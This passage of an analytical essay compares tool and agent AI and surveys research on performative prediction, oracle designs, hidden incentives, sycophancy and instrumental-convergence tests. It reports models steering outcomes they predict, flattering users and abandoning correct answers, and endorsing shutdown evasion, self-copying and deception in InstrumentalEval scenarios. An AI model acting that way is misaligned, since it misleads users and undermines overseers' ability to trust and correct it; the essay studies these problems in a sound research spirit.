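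His example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. If a person accounted for half the delay in each decision, the firm could never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, however fast its programs became, so no profitable firm can keep many people in the loop. When something goes wrong, as it did at the trading firm Knight Capital, people may struggle to find the fault before the losses mount.

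Review is less of a drawback when speed matters less. In the 60-minute job, the reviewer can start on another case while the AI works, and the company can hire more reviewers. It can also review only some of the work. If a person checks one job in ten, the average job takes two minutes, a 30-fold gain. Whether to check at all depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a review costs £10, the AI makes a serious error in one job in a hundred, and reviewers catch nine in ten of these errors. Review then pays for itself if a serious error costs more than about £1,100. By this reasoning, agents should replace chatbots first in fast, cheap, reversible work, and much later in surgery or monetary policy.

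A human reviewer can also make the results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters won by choosing among moves suggested by several programs. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, sometimes misclicks, and since then people have mainly prepared the openings. Chess is the clearest case of a person making a team worse, but it also suits machines unusually well, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning and programs can play millions of practice games.

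Gwern also argues that advice is usually a substitute for what people want. A driver wants to arrive, and an investor wants the money more than an excellent tip. YouTube, for example, replaced a system that predicted which video a viewer would watch next with one trained by reinforcement learning. In a 2019 talk, the work's lead author called it the site's largest single improvement from a launch in two years. He said the new system could "lead the users toward a different state" instead of only recommending familiar videos. The change is strong evidence of commercial pressure toward agents, and also an example of the steering that weak alignment rules out.

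Even Google Maps may be less of a tool than Karnofsky thought. Gwern points out that Google earns money from traffic and advertising, and he assumes that it constantly tests versions of Maps on users and keeps those that people use more. Each route still comes from a fixed calculation, but the company, its tests and the software together form what he calls a "secret agent", which pursues a goal.

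None of this measures how large agents' advantage is. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, judges in *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?* that agents will probably often be commercially preferable, but it doesn't estimate by how much.

### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern's more original argument is that agents will be more intelligent as well as more useful, because a system that can choose its data, its experiments and how long it thinks will make better predictions than one that can't.

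A system that chooses its own tests can need far fewer of them. Suppose an engineer wants to know the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a new alloy fails. Each test shows only whether a sample fails at one temperature. If somebody else picks the temperatures at random, it takes on the order of a thousand tests to find the answer to within a degree. If the system can choose, it tests at 500 degrees, then at 250 or 750 depending on the result, and halves the range each time. Ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Gwern cites theoretical results in which the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls in this way, from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). He says they come from toy problems, and most real questions don't allow such neat halving.

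DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is a more realistic example. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, as a tool might, and reached professional level. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that no record contained. Expert players never make certain terrible moves, so a program trained only on their games may respond badly to such moves.

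Gwern applies the idea at every level of a system, which he sums up as "it's actions all the way down". A network can choose which parts of its input to focus on, how long to keep computing, and which examples to train on. One network can also choose the design of another. At the outermost level, a system runs experiments in the world.

This argument uses the word "action" too broadly. Every current language model selects which earlier words to weight most heavily, and that doesn't make it an agent in the sense that matters for safety. Karnofsky's tool could make all its internal choices using a fixed set of data. The danger begins when a system can act on people or equipment to get new data, and a person can serve as an intermediary at that point. Under LawZero's proposal, a predictor can rank possible experiments and leave others to run them.

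How much that arrangement slows the work depends on how long an experiment takes. In a two-year drug trial, an hour for a committee to approve the plan makes no difference. A software test takes seconds, so requiring a person to approve each one would slow the work enormously. Gwern's argument about intelligence therefore comes back to his argument about bottlenecks. It implies that agents have their biggest advantage where experiments are fast, cheap and harmless, which fits their early success in software engineering.

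Gwern also says systems that make their own choices are harder to build, can need much more computation to train, and may use data less efficiently because some of it goes into learning how to choose. He still thinks they win in the end, by a margin that grows with computing power. He describes reinforcement learning as "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" but the least bad way to learn to control something complex, which is a reason to expect answering systems first and agents later.

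### The proof that an agent can imitate a tool

Gwern offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, and it is then a tool. Let A be everything an agent could do, T the part of A in which it only answers, and S the score for how well it does. Because A contains T,

the highest S in A ≥ the highest S in T.

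Where actions don't help, the agent does as well as the tool, and where they do help, it can do better.

Gwern attaches two conditions to the proof that agents are at least as good as tools. The agent needs enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and it needs to look far enough ahead to benefit from exploring. A shop with ten customers may never recover what an agent loses by trying out prices on them, while a shop with a million customers may recover it in a day. Gwern also allows that someone could accept the proof and still believe tools and agents are equally intelligent, since "at least as good" includes a tie.

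The proof is valid, but S measures only what someone has chosen to count. Suppose a purchasing tool saves a company £70,000 a year. An agent that places the orders itself saves £90,000, but each year it has a one in a hundred chance of making a £5 million blunder. That risk costs an average of £50,000 a year, which reduces the agent's net saving to £40,000. If the company counts only the savings, the agent will look better in 99 years out of 100.

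Gwern could reply that S should include the blunder. The best agent would then place no orders and match the tool's £70,000. But it would have to learn not to place them, and a loss that happens once in a century may never occur in its training. His condition about data is therefore hardest to meet for the rare disasters that make people want tools. The proof also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but a company has to use whatever its training produced. And an agent that has learned only to answer can still act, so its owners depend on its continuing to hold back, as they would not with a tool that has no means of acting.

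### Barak's forklift

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (May 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares intelligence with physical strength. The strongwoman Olga Liashchuk can carry a 300-kilogram load for 24 metres in under 20 seconds. Barak is much weaker, but with a forklift he could lift more than she can. The strength then belongs to the driver and the machine together, and the forklift has no plans of its own.

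He argues that a large predictive model can play the same role for thinking. It learns to continue a sequence, and people can put almost any problem in that form. If a model could read a year's physics papers and predict the next one, it would be a superb physicist without being an agent. Developers could then build an agent from it with some further training or just a suitable prompt. Barak estimated that predictive training accounted for 99.9 per cent of the computation behind a system like GPT-3.5, and that a light "adapter" turned the result into a chatbot. His reasoning, which is close to Ord's, is that no developer could make trillions of small adjustments to a model if it had to act and receive a reward before each one, so most of the intelligence has to come from existing data.

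Readers asked Barak how this answered Gwern. He replied that he wasn't defending the position that Gwern attacks. He accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he doesn't claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits or that people must always stay in the loop. He thinks tools and agents specialise more than they compete, with prediction supplying the intelligence that agents use. He therefore concedes all of Gwern's economic argument and disputes only the idea that agents will also be the main source of intelligence.

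#### How thin the layer is now

The figure of 99.9 per cent is out of date. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it used ten times as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. This doesn't tell us reinforcement learning's share of Grok 4's training computation, which depends on its share for Grok 3. If nothing else changed, a share of 1 per cent for Grok 3 would have risen to about 9 per cent for Grok 4, and a share of 10 per cent would have risen to more than half. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* says that OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training for GPT-5 because extra computation brought better returns there.

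*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used models of several sizes to estimate which split of a fixed training budget between prediction and reinforcement learning earns the highest reward. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 per cent in a model with 50 million adjustable numbers to about 28 per cent in one with 680 million. Prediction still took most of the budget, as Barak would expect, but reinforcement learning's share was too large to call a thin layer. The leading models are over a thousand times larger, so the trend may not continue that far.

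Industry reports also suggest a shift toward reinforcement learning, but they give less evidence about how computation is split between it and prediction. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) claim that the major gains in ability now come from more reinforcement learning, as they had predicted the previous June. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, now works mostly on reinforcement learning. But a data supplier would see that shift even if prediction still took most of the computation, because the text for prediction already exists, while tasks for reinforcement learning have to be created.

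The share of computation may be the wrong measure of safety. A forklift's driver weighs far less than the forklift but decides where it goes. If a few steps of reinforcement learning can greatly change how well a model does a task, as *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports, a final stage that uses little computation could also change what the model uses its knowledge for. Barak says that his picture doesn't solve alignment. In the same discussion, Kokotajlo agreed that predictive training gives mostly intelligence and little agency, but added that competition pushes people to turn the result into an agent.

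Barak infers that if many agents get their intelligence from the same predictor, a world of many competing agents becomes more likely than one in which a single agent dominates. He calls such a world different, though not necessarily safer. The inference depends on who controls the predictor, because a company could keep its best model for its own agents.

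## Whether a prediction can avoid steering what it predicts

People will act on a predictor's forecasts no matter who controls it, and their actions can change the events it forecasts. A traffic warning sends drivers onto other roads, and a newspaper that predicts a bank run may cause one. Researchers call a prediction performative if it changes the probability of the event it predicts.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how much they invest and how hard everyone works. If the oracle announces 0.1, her chance of success becomes 10 per cent, and if it announces 0.9, her chance becomes 90 per cent. An announcement of 0.8 would also prove accurate, but it is unstable, because a slightly higher or lower announcement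 would move her true chance even further from 0.8 than the announcement was.

Each of these numbers is a self-consistent answer, a prediction that is still correct after the oracle announces it. If f(*p*) is the founder's chance of success once she hears *p*, a self-consistent answer is a fixed point, where f(*p*) = *p*. In 1954 the economists Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, used this idea to rebut the claim that no public prediction of social events can be correct. They showed that at least one self-consistent answer exists if people's reaction varies continuously with the announcement.

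But several predictions may be true once announced, as all three numbers are here, so truthfulness doesn't help the oracle choose among them. Weak alignment also requires that the oracle not choose an answer for its effects. That rules out picking 0.9 because the founder would like it, but leaves open how the oracle should pick.

### How a score for accuracy rewards predictable worlds

Suppose the developers score forecasts by squared error. The outcome *y* is 1 if the company succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the loss for announcing *p* is (*p* − *y*)². On average this comes to

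(*p* − f(*p*))² + f(*p*)(1 − f(*p*)).

The first term measures how wrong the forecast is. The second measures how uncertain the event is, and is largest when the chance is one half. A forecast of tomorrow's rain doesn't affect the rain, so the second term is fixed and announcing the true chance minimizes the loss. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. In the founder's case, though, the announcement changes both terms.

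Heitzig gives a formula for her reaction to any single number, and it supplies the chances in this table:

| Announcement | Resulting chance of success | Loss from error | Loss from uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |

Of the three accurate answers, 0.1 and 0.9 score better than 0.8 because they make the outcome more predictable. These two answers score the same, even though one leads to probable failure for the company and the other to probable success. Announcing certain failure or certain success scores better still, although either forecast will be wrong one time in twenty.

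A system can steer what it predicts without intending to. Suppose a company runs two forecasters for a year on many founders in the same position. One always announces 0.8, the other always announces 0.9, and both turn out to be perfectly calibrated. The company keeps the second because its average loss is 0.09 rather than 0.16. If the company continues to select this way, it will end up with forecasters that make events more predictable.

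This kind of selection requires training on outcomes that the forecasts have influenced, and consequence-invariant training prevents it by comparing models only on a fixed dataset. But a model that already had the goal of scoring well, and had information that people would read its answers, could infer which forecast would score best once announced, even without training on outcomes from deployment.

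### Retraining until the forecast holds

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining the model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when the model itself causes the change. In one of its examples, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

They distinguish two kinds of model. A stable model is the best one for the data that result from using it, so retraining leaves it unchanged. An optimal model has the lowest loss once its influence on the data is taken into account. In one of their examples, a coin's bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.6 + 0.2*p* when the forecast is *p*. If a forecaster starts at 0.70, heads will come up 74 per cent of the time. If she then forecasts 0.74, the figure will be 74.8 per cent. Her forecasts will approach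 0.75, which is both stable and accurate.

The optimal forecast is about 0.83. The coin then lands heads only 77 per cent of the time, so the forecast is wrong, but the exaggeration makes the coin more predictable and lowers the expected loss from 0.1875 to about 0.1833. The gain is small, but a system that searched for the lowest loss would find this forecast.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and curves upward strongly enough, and if small changes in the model have only small effects on the data. If any condition fails, retraining may never converge. They also give conditions under which every stable model is close to every optimal one, as in the coin example.

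Retraining avoids the incentive to exaggerate because each round treats the latest data as given, but the forecasts can still do harm. Suppose a developer retrains a forecaster on one group after another of founders who react as Heitzig's does. If the first forecast is 0.40, the next ones are about 0.31, 0.23 and 0.17, and they end at 0.10. If the first is 0.85, they climb to 0.90. Starting at 0.40 therefore leaves most of these founders without a company, even though the procedure doesn't reward failure.

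Checking forecasts against results wouldn't reveal whether the predictor had influenced those results. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes how to find predictors that shape outcomes while giving forecasts that no efficient computation can distinguish from the true outcomes. Meeting that standard doesn't establish that a predictor is good.

### How a change in training can expose an incentive

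*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested when a learning system starts to exploit its influence on its data. It calls an incentive hidden if influencing the data would improve the system's performance but the system behaves as though it wouldn't.

In the simplest test, a model predicts two random numbers, each scattered around zero. The best forecast for both is zero. But whenever the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other has no scatter at the next step and is easy to predict. The model can therefore accept a worse score now to make its next prediction easier.

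Models trained in the ordinary way almost never did this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a model side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth, slightly changing the duplicates' settings. With large populations, the surviving models often gave the false forecast. The researchers had kept the same measure of success and added only this procedure, which compared models after their forecasts had taken effect.

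Another test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each model played against its own previous move. Cooperating reduced a model's reward by half a point in the current round and raised it by a whole point in the next. The models were supposed to maximise only the current reward, so they should never have cooperated, but under population-based training they often did.

One common method, Q-learning, sometimes produced the same behaviour without any selection between models. In three of five runs, the model kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so rewards from earlier cooperation tended to arrive while it was cooperating again, and Q-learning credited them to the current move. Even if developers ban selection between deployed models, they therefore still have to be careful about training a model on data that its own behaviour has shaped.

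The researchers' remedy, context swapping, moves each model between several copies of the environment, so that another model benefits from its influence. In both simple tests this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, though with ten models and very frequent selection the models still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

It didn't work well in a more realistic simulation, where a system recommended news articles and was scored on how well it predicted clicks. Showing people a topic increased their interest in it, and people who disliked the top article used the service less. Population-based training improved the predictions sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. The extra change appeared only once accuracy passed 60 per cent, which suggests weaker systems couldn't exploit the incentive.

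The experiments used tiny models in worlds that the researchers had designed to contain the incentive. They show that selection can uncover such an incentive, but not how often it does so in commercial systems. Context swapping would also be hard to use for many of the forecasts people care about most, such as those about the national economy, because there is no second economy to swap with.

### Why a better scoring rule is not enough

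Squared error may be the wrong score. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) examined whether any proper scoring rule would ensure that the best-scoring answer is self-consistent.

For squared error, setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives

*p* − f(*p*) = f′(*p*)(*p* − ½),

where f′ is how much the true chance moves for each small change in the forecast. The left side is the forecast's error. It is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or equals one half. Otherwise, if a higher forecast raises the true chance, the best-scoring forecast is too far from one half. This is the exaggeration in the coin example, where the error is 0.2 × 0.33, or about 0.07.

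Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule, not just squared error, has cases where the only self-consistent answer scores worse than another answer. This includes the logarithmic score used to train language models, though the problem doesn't arise in predictive training because the text is fixed. If forecasts affect outcomes in a smooth but otherwise random way, the best-scoring answer is almost never self-consistent, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In 948 simulated worlds with five possible outcomes each, the distance between the best-scoring answer and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

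For yes-or-no questions, some scoring rules can make the error as small as the designer likes, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. These rules must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Suppose the true chance moves at most half as much as the forecast, and the designer wants an error of no more than 0.01. Under one such rule, accuracy then matters about 360 times as much near two thirds as near one half. A model trained this way might be very bad at predicting chances near one half. If several answers were self-consistent, the rule would still favour the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

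In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had reached a more hopeful result for yes-or-no questions, finding a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation. Chan's model includes audits and assumes that forecasts affect the world in particular ways.

#### Scoring only the error

Another approach is to remove the uncertainty term from the score. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that forecasts can be scored correctly with an unbiased estimate of the distance between the forecast and the probabilities it brings about. For squared error, this distance is (*p* − f(*p*))², where *p* is the forecast and f(*p*) is the resulting probability. One way to estimate it is to observe two independent outcomes, *y*₁ and *y*₂, that follow the same forecast and multiply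 the errors, (*p* − *y*₁)(*p* − *y*₂).

By this measure 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 all have an expected loss of zero, so the score does not reward the oracle for favoring more predictable worlds. But the method needs a group of cases similar enough to count as repeats, and the founder launches her company only once. Such a group is realistic for loan applicants but not for wars or elections. The method also does not determine which of the three numbers the oracle should announce.

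### Forecasting each possible response

An oracle can sometimes avoid the problem by answering a different question. Boeken and colleagues use the example of a government that imposes social distancing if it hears that a large wave of Covid-19 is more than 50 per cent likely. Suppose distancing always prevents the wave and the wave always comes without it. Then no single forecast can be right. A forecast of 80 per cent prevents the wave, and a forecast of 20 per cent lets it happen. (There is no self-consistent answer because the government's reaction jumps at 50 per cent.)

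The oracle could instead say that the wave will come if there is no distancing and won't come if there is. Both statements stay true whatever the government does. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures for several levels of emissions.

This works only if the conditions cover every way the forecast affects the outcome. An oracle could give the founder one probability for each amount of investment, but if the forecast also affects how hard she works, it still influences the outcome it predicts. A forecast for every combination of investment, effort and morale might be too long to use.

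Scoring can also reward an oracle for a false forecast. Suppose the founder can sell to hospitals, with a 60 per cent chance of success, or to schools, with a 10 per cent chance. If the oracle reports these odds, she chooses hospitals and the oracle's expected loss is 0.24. If it falsely gives hospitals a 5 per cent chance, she chooses schools and its expected loss is 0.09. She never sells to hospitals, so nobody finds out that the forecast was false.

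Boeken and colleagues show that a score can prevent this if it also rises with the decision-maker's success. Such a score rewards honesty, but it also gives the oracle a stake in what happens after it answers, which weak alignment is supposed to exclude.

### Forecasting a world without the forecast

Armstrong and O'Rorke's *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposed a "counterfactual oracle", which is scored only on answers nobody reads, to remove its incentive to influence events through its answers. For example, a random device might delete one answer in a hundred before anyone sees it. The developers would score the oracle on the deleted answers and give it the same fixed reward for all the others.

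In Heitzig's example, the founder's chance of success is 40 per cent if she gets no answer. The oracle's expected loss is then (*p* − 0.4)² + 0.24. Its answer no longer affects the uncertainty, so announcing 0.4 minimises its expected loss. People will still react to the 99 answers they read, but their reactions don't affect the oracle's loss.

Heitzig objects that such an answer describes a situation the founder isn't in, because she knows when she asks that she will read it. By his formula, reading a forecast of 0.4 lowers her chance to about 31 per cent, so an honest forecast is wrong by the time she uses it. He notes that LawZero had also suggested asking counterfactual questions, including in its 2026 overview.

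The objection is strongest when someone wants to know what will happen to her after she reads the forecast. It is weaker for warnings, because a health minister who asks how many people will fall ill if nobody reacts can use the answer to decide how much to do, even though the actual number will then differ.

Deleting answers also has practical drawbacks. If one answer in a hundred is deleted, developers need 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. A higher rate would give them more data but leave more people without an answer. A founder whose answer is deleted can't ask again, because the replacement would influence the outcome developers use for scoring. She may have to go without an answer for years, until the company has succeeded or failed.

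Armstrong and O'Rorke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which must pick its answer from a short list. A choice between eight answers carries only three bits of information, too little for a detailed plan or a persuasive paragraph. But if the founder's list consists of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the oracle's choice is enough to decide how her company will probably fare. The list limits how an oracle can steer but doesn't remove its incentive to do so. It also rules out answers that nobody thought to include, such as the design of a new drug.

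### Choosing by rules that people can audit

The founder wanted to know what would happen once she had read the forecast, and Scientist AI answers that question. In the July 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, the predictor estimates what would happen after each possible announcement, and the scaffold decides which announcement to make.

The predictor treats the announcement as an intervention, something set from outside, rather than as evidence about the company. If strong companies usually get high forecasts, a predictor that treated a forecast of 0.9 as evidence might infer that the company's product was already good. Treating the announcement as an intervention rules out this inference, so the announcement can affect only the predictor's estimates of later events. Developers can teach the predictor the difference by setting up toy situations where forecasts have effects and adding the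 results to the training data.

The scaffold then looks for a number *q* that satisfies

*q* = Q(success | do(announcement = *q*)),

where Q is the predictor's estimate and "do" marks the intervention. If there are several solutions, it chooses by explicit rules that people have written and can audit. If there is none, it can release the number that misses by the least. That may not be much help. In the Covid-19 example the least bad forecast is about 50 per cent, although the government's reaction makes the outcome certain.

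One possible rule is to prefer the answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If the harm is bankruptcy, this favours telling the founder 0.9. But that forecast may also attract far more investment, which would be lost if the company failed, so a rule that counts investors' losses might favour 0.1. The system's designers therefore steer the founder's future by choosing the rule, though she can at least find out which rule they chose.

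The predictor also has to estimate what would have happened after announcements that nobody made. If the scaffold reports 0.9 to the founder, nobody can observe how she would have done after hearing 0.1. Heitzig lists this as an open problem for his own proposal, which relies on the same kind of estimate.

### Reporting every answer the rule allows

Heitzig accepts that an oracle's answers influence people, since that is why people consult one. He wants to remove the oracle's choice between self-consistent answers, because a capable system could learn to use that choice to bring about outcomes it prefers. His oracle reports a set of probabilities, and a fixed rule determines the set.

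The rule allows for readers who take only part of the answer seriously. A founder who hears "between 0.1 and 0.4" might act as though the oracle had said 0.2. Heitzig therefore requires the set to contain exactly the chances of success that could result from her adopting any part of it, including no part at all. In symbols,

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C},

where C is the reported set and C′ is whatever part of it she acts on.

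The oracle can build the set step by step. It starts with her chance if she hears nothing, which is 0.40. Hearing 0.40 would lower her chance to 0.31, so the oracle adds 0.31. Hearing only 0.31 would make her chance 0.23, and hearing both numbers would make it about 0.27, so the oracle adds those too and continues in the same way. A theorem about ordered sets guarantees that a smallest set satisfying the rule always exists. If the announcement has no effect on the event, the set contains just one number, the ordinary forecast.

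In Heitzig's full example, the smallest set contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. This would be awkward to report, so he also considers a version that allows only intervals. The founder is then told "between 0.1 and 0.4". The lower end is her chance without an answer, and the upper end is the self-consistent answer she would reach by asking repeatedly.

The interval leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, even though either would be correct if the oracle announced it. Heitzig offers an alternative that includes every self-consistent number, but it gives the founder an interval from 0.1 to 0.9. That interval reflects how much depends on the announcement, but it hardly helps her decide whether to give up her job. A range may be more useful to Scientist AI's guardrail, which could release an answer only if the highest estimate of harm were acceptable, and pass unclear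 cases to a person.

Heitzig calls the choice between the two rules "a real modelling decision". By his formula, the founder's chance of success is about 22 per cent if she hears "between 0.1 and 0.4" and 41 per cent if she hears "between 0.1 and 0.9". The people who choose the oracle's rule, rather than the oracle itself, determine which range she hears, and their choice can nearly double or nearly halve her chance of success.

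## Whether systems trained to predict or answer acquire goals

LawZero's scaffold and Heitzig's sets of answers both rely on a predictor that has no preference about what happens to the founder. If training had given the predictor such a preference, it could skew its estimates, and the rule would turn them into a biased answer.

Researchers can't reliably read a model's goals from its internal numbers, so they compare how models behave after different kinds of training. A forum post, *power seeking agents will likely be developed*, argues that predictive training creates a simulator, which imitates whoever might have written the text it receives. Reinforcement learning on long tasks would then turn the simulator into a system that chooses actions for their results. Experiments up to late 2026 only partly support this idea.

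### How a predictor can imitate an agent

A language model can complete a half-written letter in which a swindler asks a widow for money. The letter serves the swindler's goal, but predictive training does not reward the model for getting the widow to pay.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) illustrates what a predictive model has to represent with the example of a camera watching a diamond in a vault. To predict the camera's pictures, a model must account for the vault, any thieves and the camera itself. If it expects a thief to take the diamond and hide the theft with a screen displaying an image of it, the model will predict a picture of a diamond, because that is what the camera will show. A language model's "camera" is the whole process that puts text on the internet and then into the training data. The model treats a prompt as something this camera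 has seen, and infers what sort of author and circumstances produced it.

Changing the implied author can change the answer. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. They then added that the document was a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, and it wrote a report that claimed to present one. (This version of GPT-3.5 had also had some training on human approval.)

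The most likely author may be another AI. An exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 must have come from great human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a program. Suppose people ask a predictor for a complete solution to the alignment problem, dated next year. With invented figures, it might see a 1 in 1,000 chance that human researchers will publish a real solution, and a 2 in 1,000 chance that a deceptive AI will publish a fake one to manipulate its readers. Given that the document exists, the chance that it is the fake is

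0.002 / (0.001 + 0.002) = 2/3.

An accurate predictor would therefore write the fake two times out of three, without wanting to deceive anyone. It wouldn't have to be superintelligent either. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it would be unwise to trust even a human researcher who was trying to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would.

This makes prediction safest in a world where dangerous AI was unlikely to appear anyway. One proposed improvement is to ask the model to predict what people working without AI would produce, and to label its training text with sources and dates so that users can specify a source and date. Scientist AI's separation of facts from claims has a similar purpose.

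A model may also recognise that it is continuing its own text. Any continuation it writes is then a correct prediction, so accuracy no longer determines which one it writes, as in the case of the founder with three self-consistent forecasts.

All this assumes that training a model to predict produces a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues list other things a successful language model could be, from a loose collection of rules of thumb to an agent that only pretends to predict. They consider a deceptive agent relatively unlikely, partly because prediction is a simple objective, but they had no way to check by looking inside a model.

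#### A model with only predictive training

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, compared three versions of Qwen3, a family of open models. One had only predictive training, another had learned to follow instructions, and a third had learned to reason at length. He gave them the 76 scenarios of InstrumentalEval, a test that gives models openings to evade shutdown, copy themselves or deceive people. Each scenario ended with a short instruction that either encouraged the model to protect its ability to finish the job or forbade deception and resistance. Another AI then judged whether the reply proposed or endorsed such behaviour. The larger models did so in these shares of their usable replies:

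| Version of Qwen3 | Encouraged | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive training only | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| Trained to follow instructions | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| Trained to reason at length | 73.2% | 4.2% |

The purely predictive model often wrote like a scheming agent, although nobody had rewarded it for achieving anything. Imitation is enough to explain this, since many of the scenarios read like the opening of a story about a dangerous AI. Later training made the models follow the final instruction more closely, whether it encouraged or discouraged scheming. Hoscilowicz didn't test the scenarios without such an instruction, so we can't tell from the figures whether later training made scheming more or less common by default.

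They do support the critics of Soares who said that a model able to plan for one outcome can usually plan for another. A system whose apparent goals change with one added sentence doesn't have the fixed goals that would make it resist its users. It may still be dangerous if someone adds a sentence that gives it a harmful goal.

### Answers shaped by the reader's approval

Companies train chatbots partly on human approval, and Bengio and colleagues think this adds pressure to steer people. Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, is the best-studied example of answers being shaped by their effect on the reader.

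Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured how often an assistant agreed with users' stated opinions. It agreed 71.7 per cent of the time in its ordinary form, 54.8 per cent with an objective persona and 89.5 per cent with a strongly sycophantic one. If each question had two sides and the users were evenly split, an assistant that ignored their views would agree half the time, so the objective persona removed most of the excess agreement. In two further studies, people discussed disputed policies or wrote emails with an assistant that had one of four personas. The objective assistant led them to expand their emails more than a mildly sycophantic one did, but the quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly.

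Flattery may also affect how people feel about each other. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared an assistant that affirmed users' views with one that stayed neutral. Two of its studies also included an assistant that challenged users. All the assistants had the same instructions on tone and format, which isolates the effect of agreement. As the title indicates, people found dealing with others harder and less rewarding after using the flattering assistant.

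*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) collects results from the previous year. In tests on medical and mathematical questions, models behaved sycophantically in 58.2 per cent of cases, and in 14.7 per cent they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one after the user disagreed. Another study found that models moved further towards a user's belief than the evidence justified. The 14.7 per cent figure matters most for weak alignment, because in those cases the user's disagreement was enough to make the model abandon a correct answer.

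Sycophantic answers can have large effects on people's judgments and intentions. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 804 people read AI responses to hypothetical personal conflicts, and 800 others discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. In the hypothetical conflicts, sycophantic answers raised people's ratings of how right they were by 2.04 points on a seven-point scale and lowered their willingness to repair the conflict by 1.45 points. In the real conflicts, the changes were 1.04 and 0.49 points.

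*A Rational Analysis* reviews research that found people also tend to rate sycophantic answers as better. Training on such ratings should therefore make a model more sycophantic. But none of these studies compared the same model before and after approval training, so they don't establish how much of the flattery came from that training. A pure predictor might flatter users too, because its training data would contain many conversations in which people agree with whoever they are talking to.

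Agreeing with everybody isn't necessarily a goal either. A model might have learned it as a fixed habit and would then keep agreeing even if it found out that its judges now preferred an argument, whereas a model that aimed at approval would start to argue. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warned of a more strategic kind of influence, in which a question-answering model has an incentive to steer people away from difficult topics. That would be close to Bostrom's oracle with a record to protect, but experiments that measure only agreement can't detect it.

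### Reinforcement learning on reasoning

Companies also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. A useful oracle would probably need this training, so how the training affects a model's goals matters even if the finished system never acts.

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 versions of one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved during its later training. They used the same 76 scenarios as Hoscilowicz, without his added instructions. In one scenario, an AI organising a climate conference learns that influential sceptics may disrupt it, and is asked whether it would consider subtle ways of handling them.

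The earliest version tested had been trained on examples of good answers, and the judge found scheming in 25.0 per cent of its replies. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised this to 38.2 per cent. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems raised it to 46.1 per cent after 200 steps, but it then fell to 11.8 per cent in the final model. A larger model from the same family started at 35.5 per cent and finished at 22.4 per cent.

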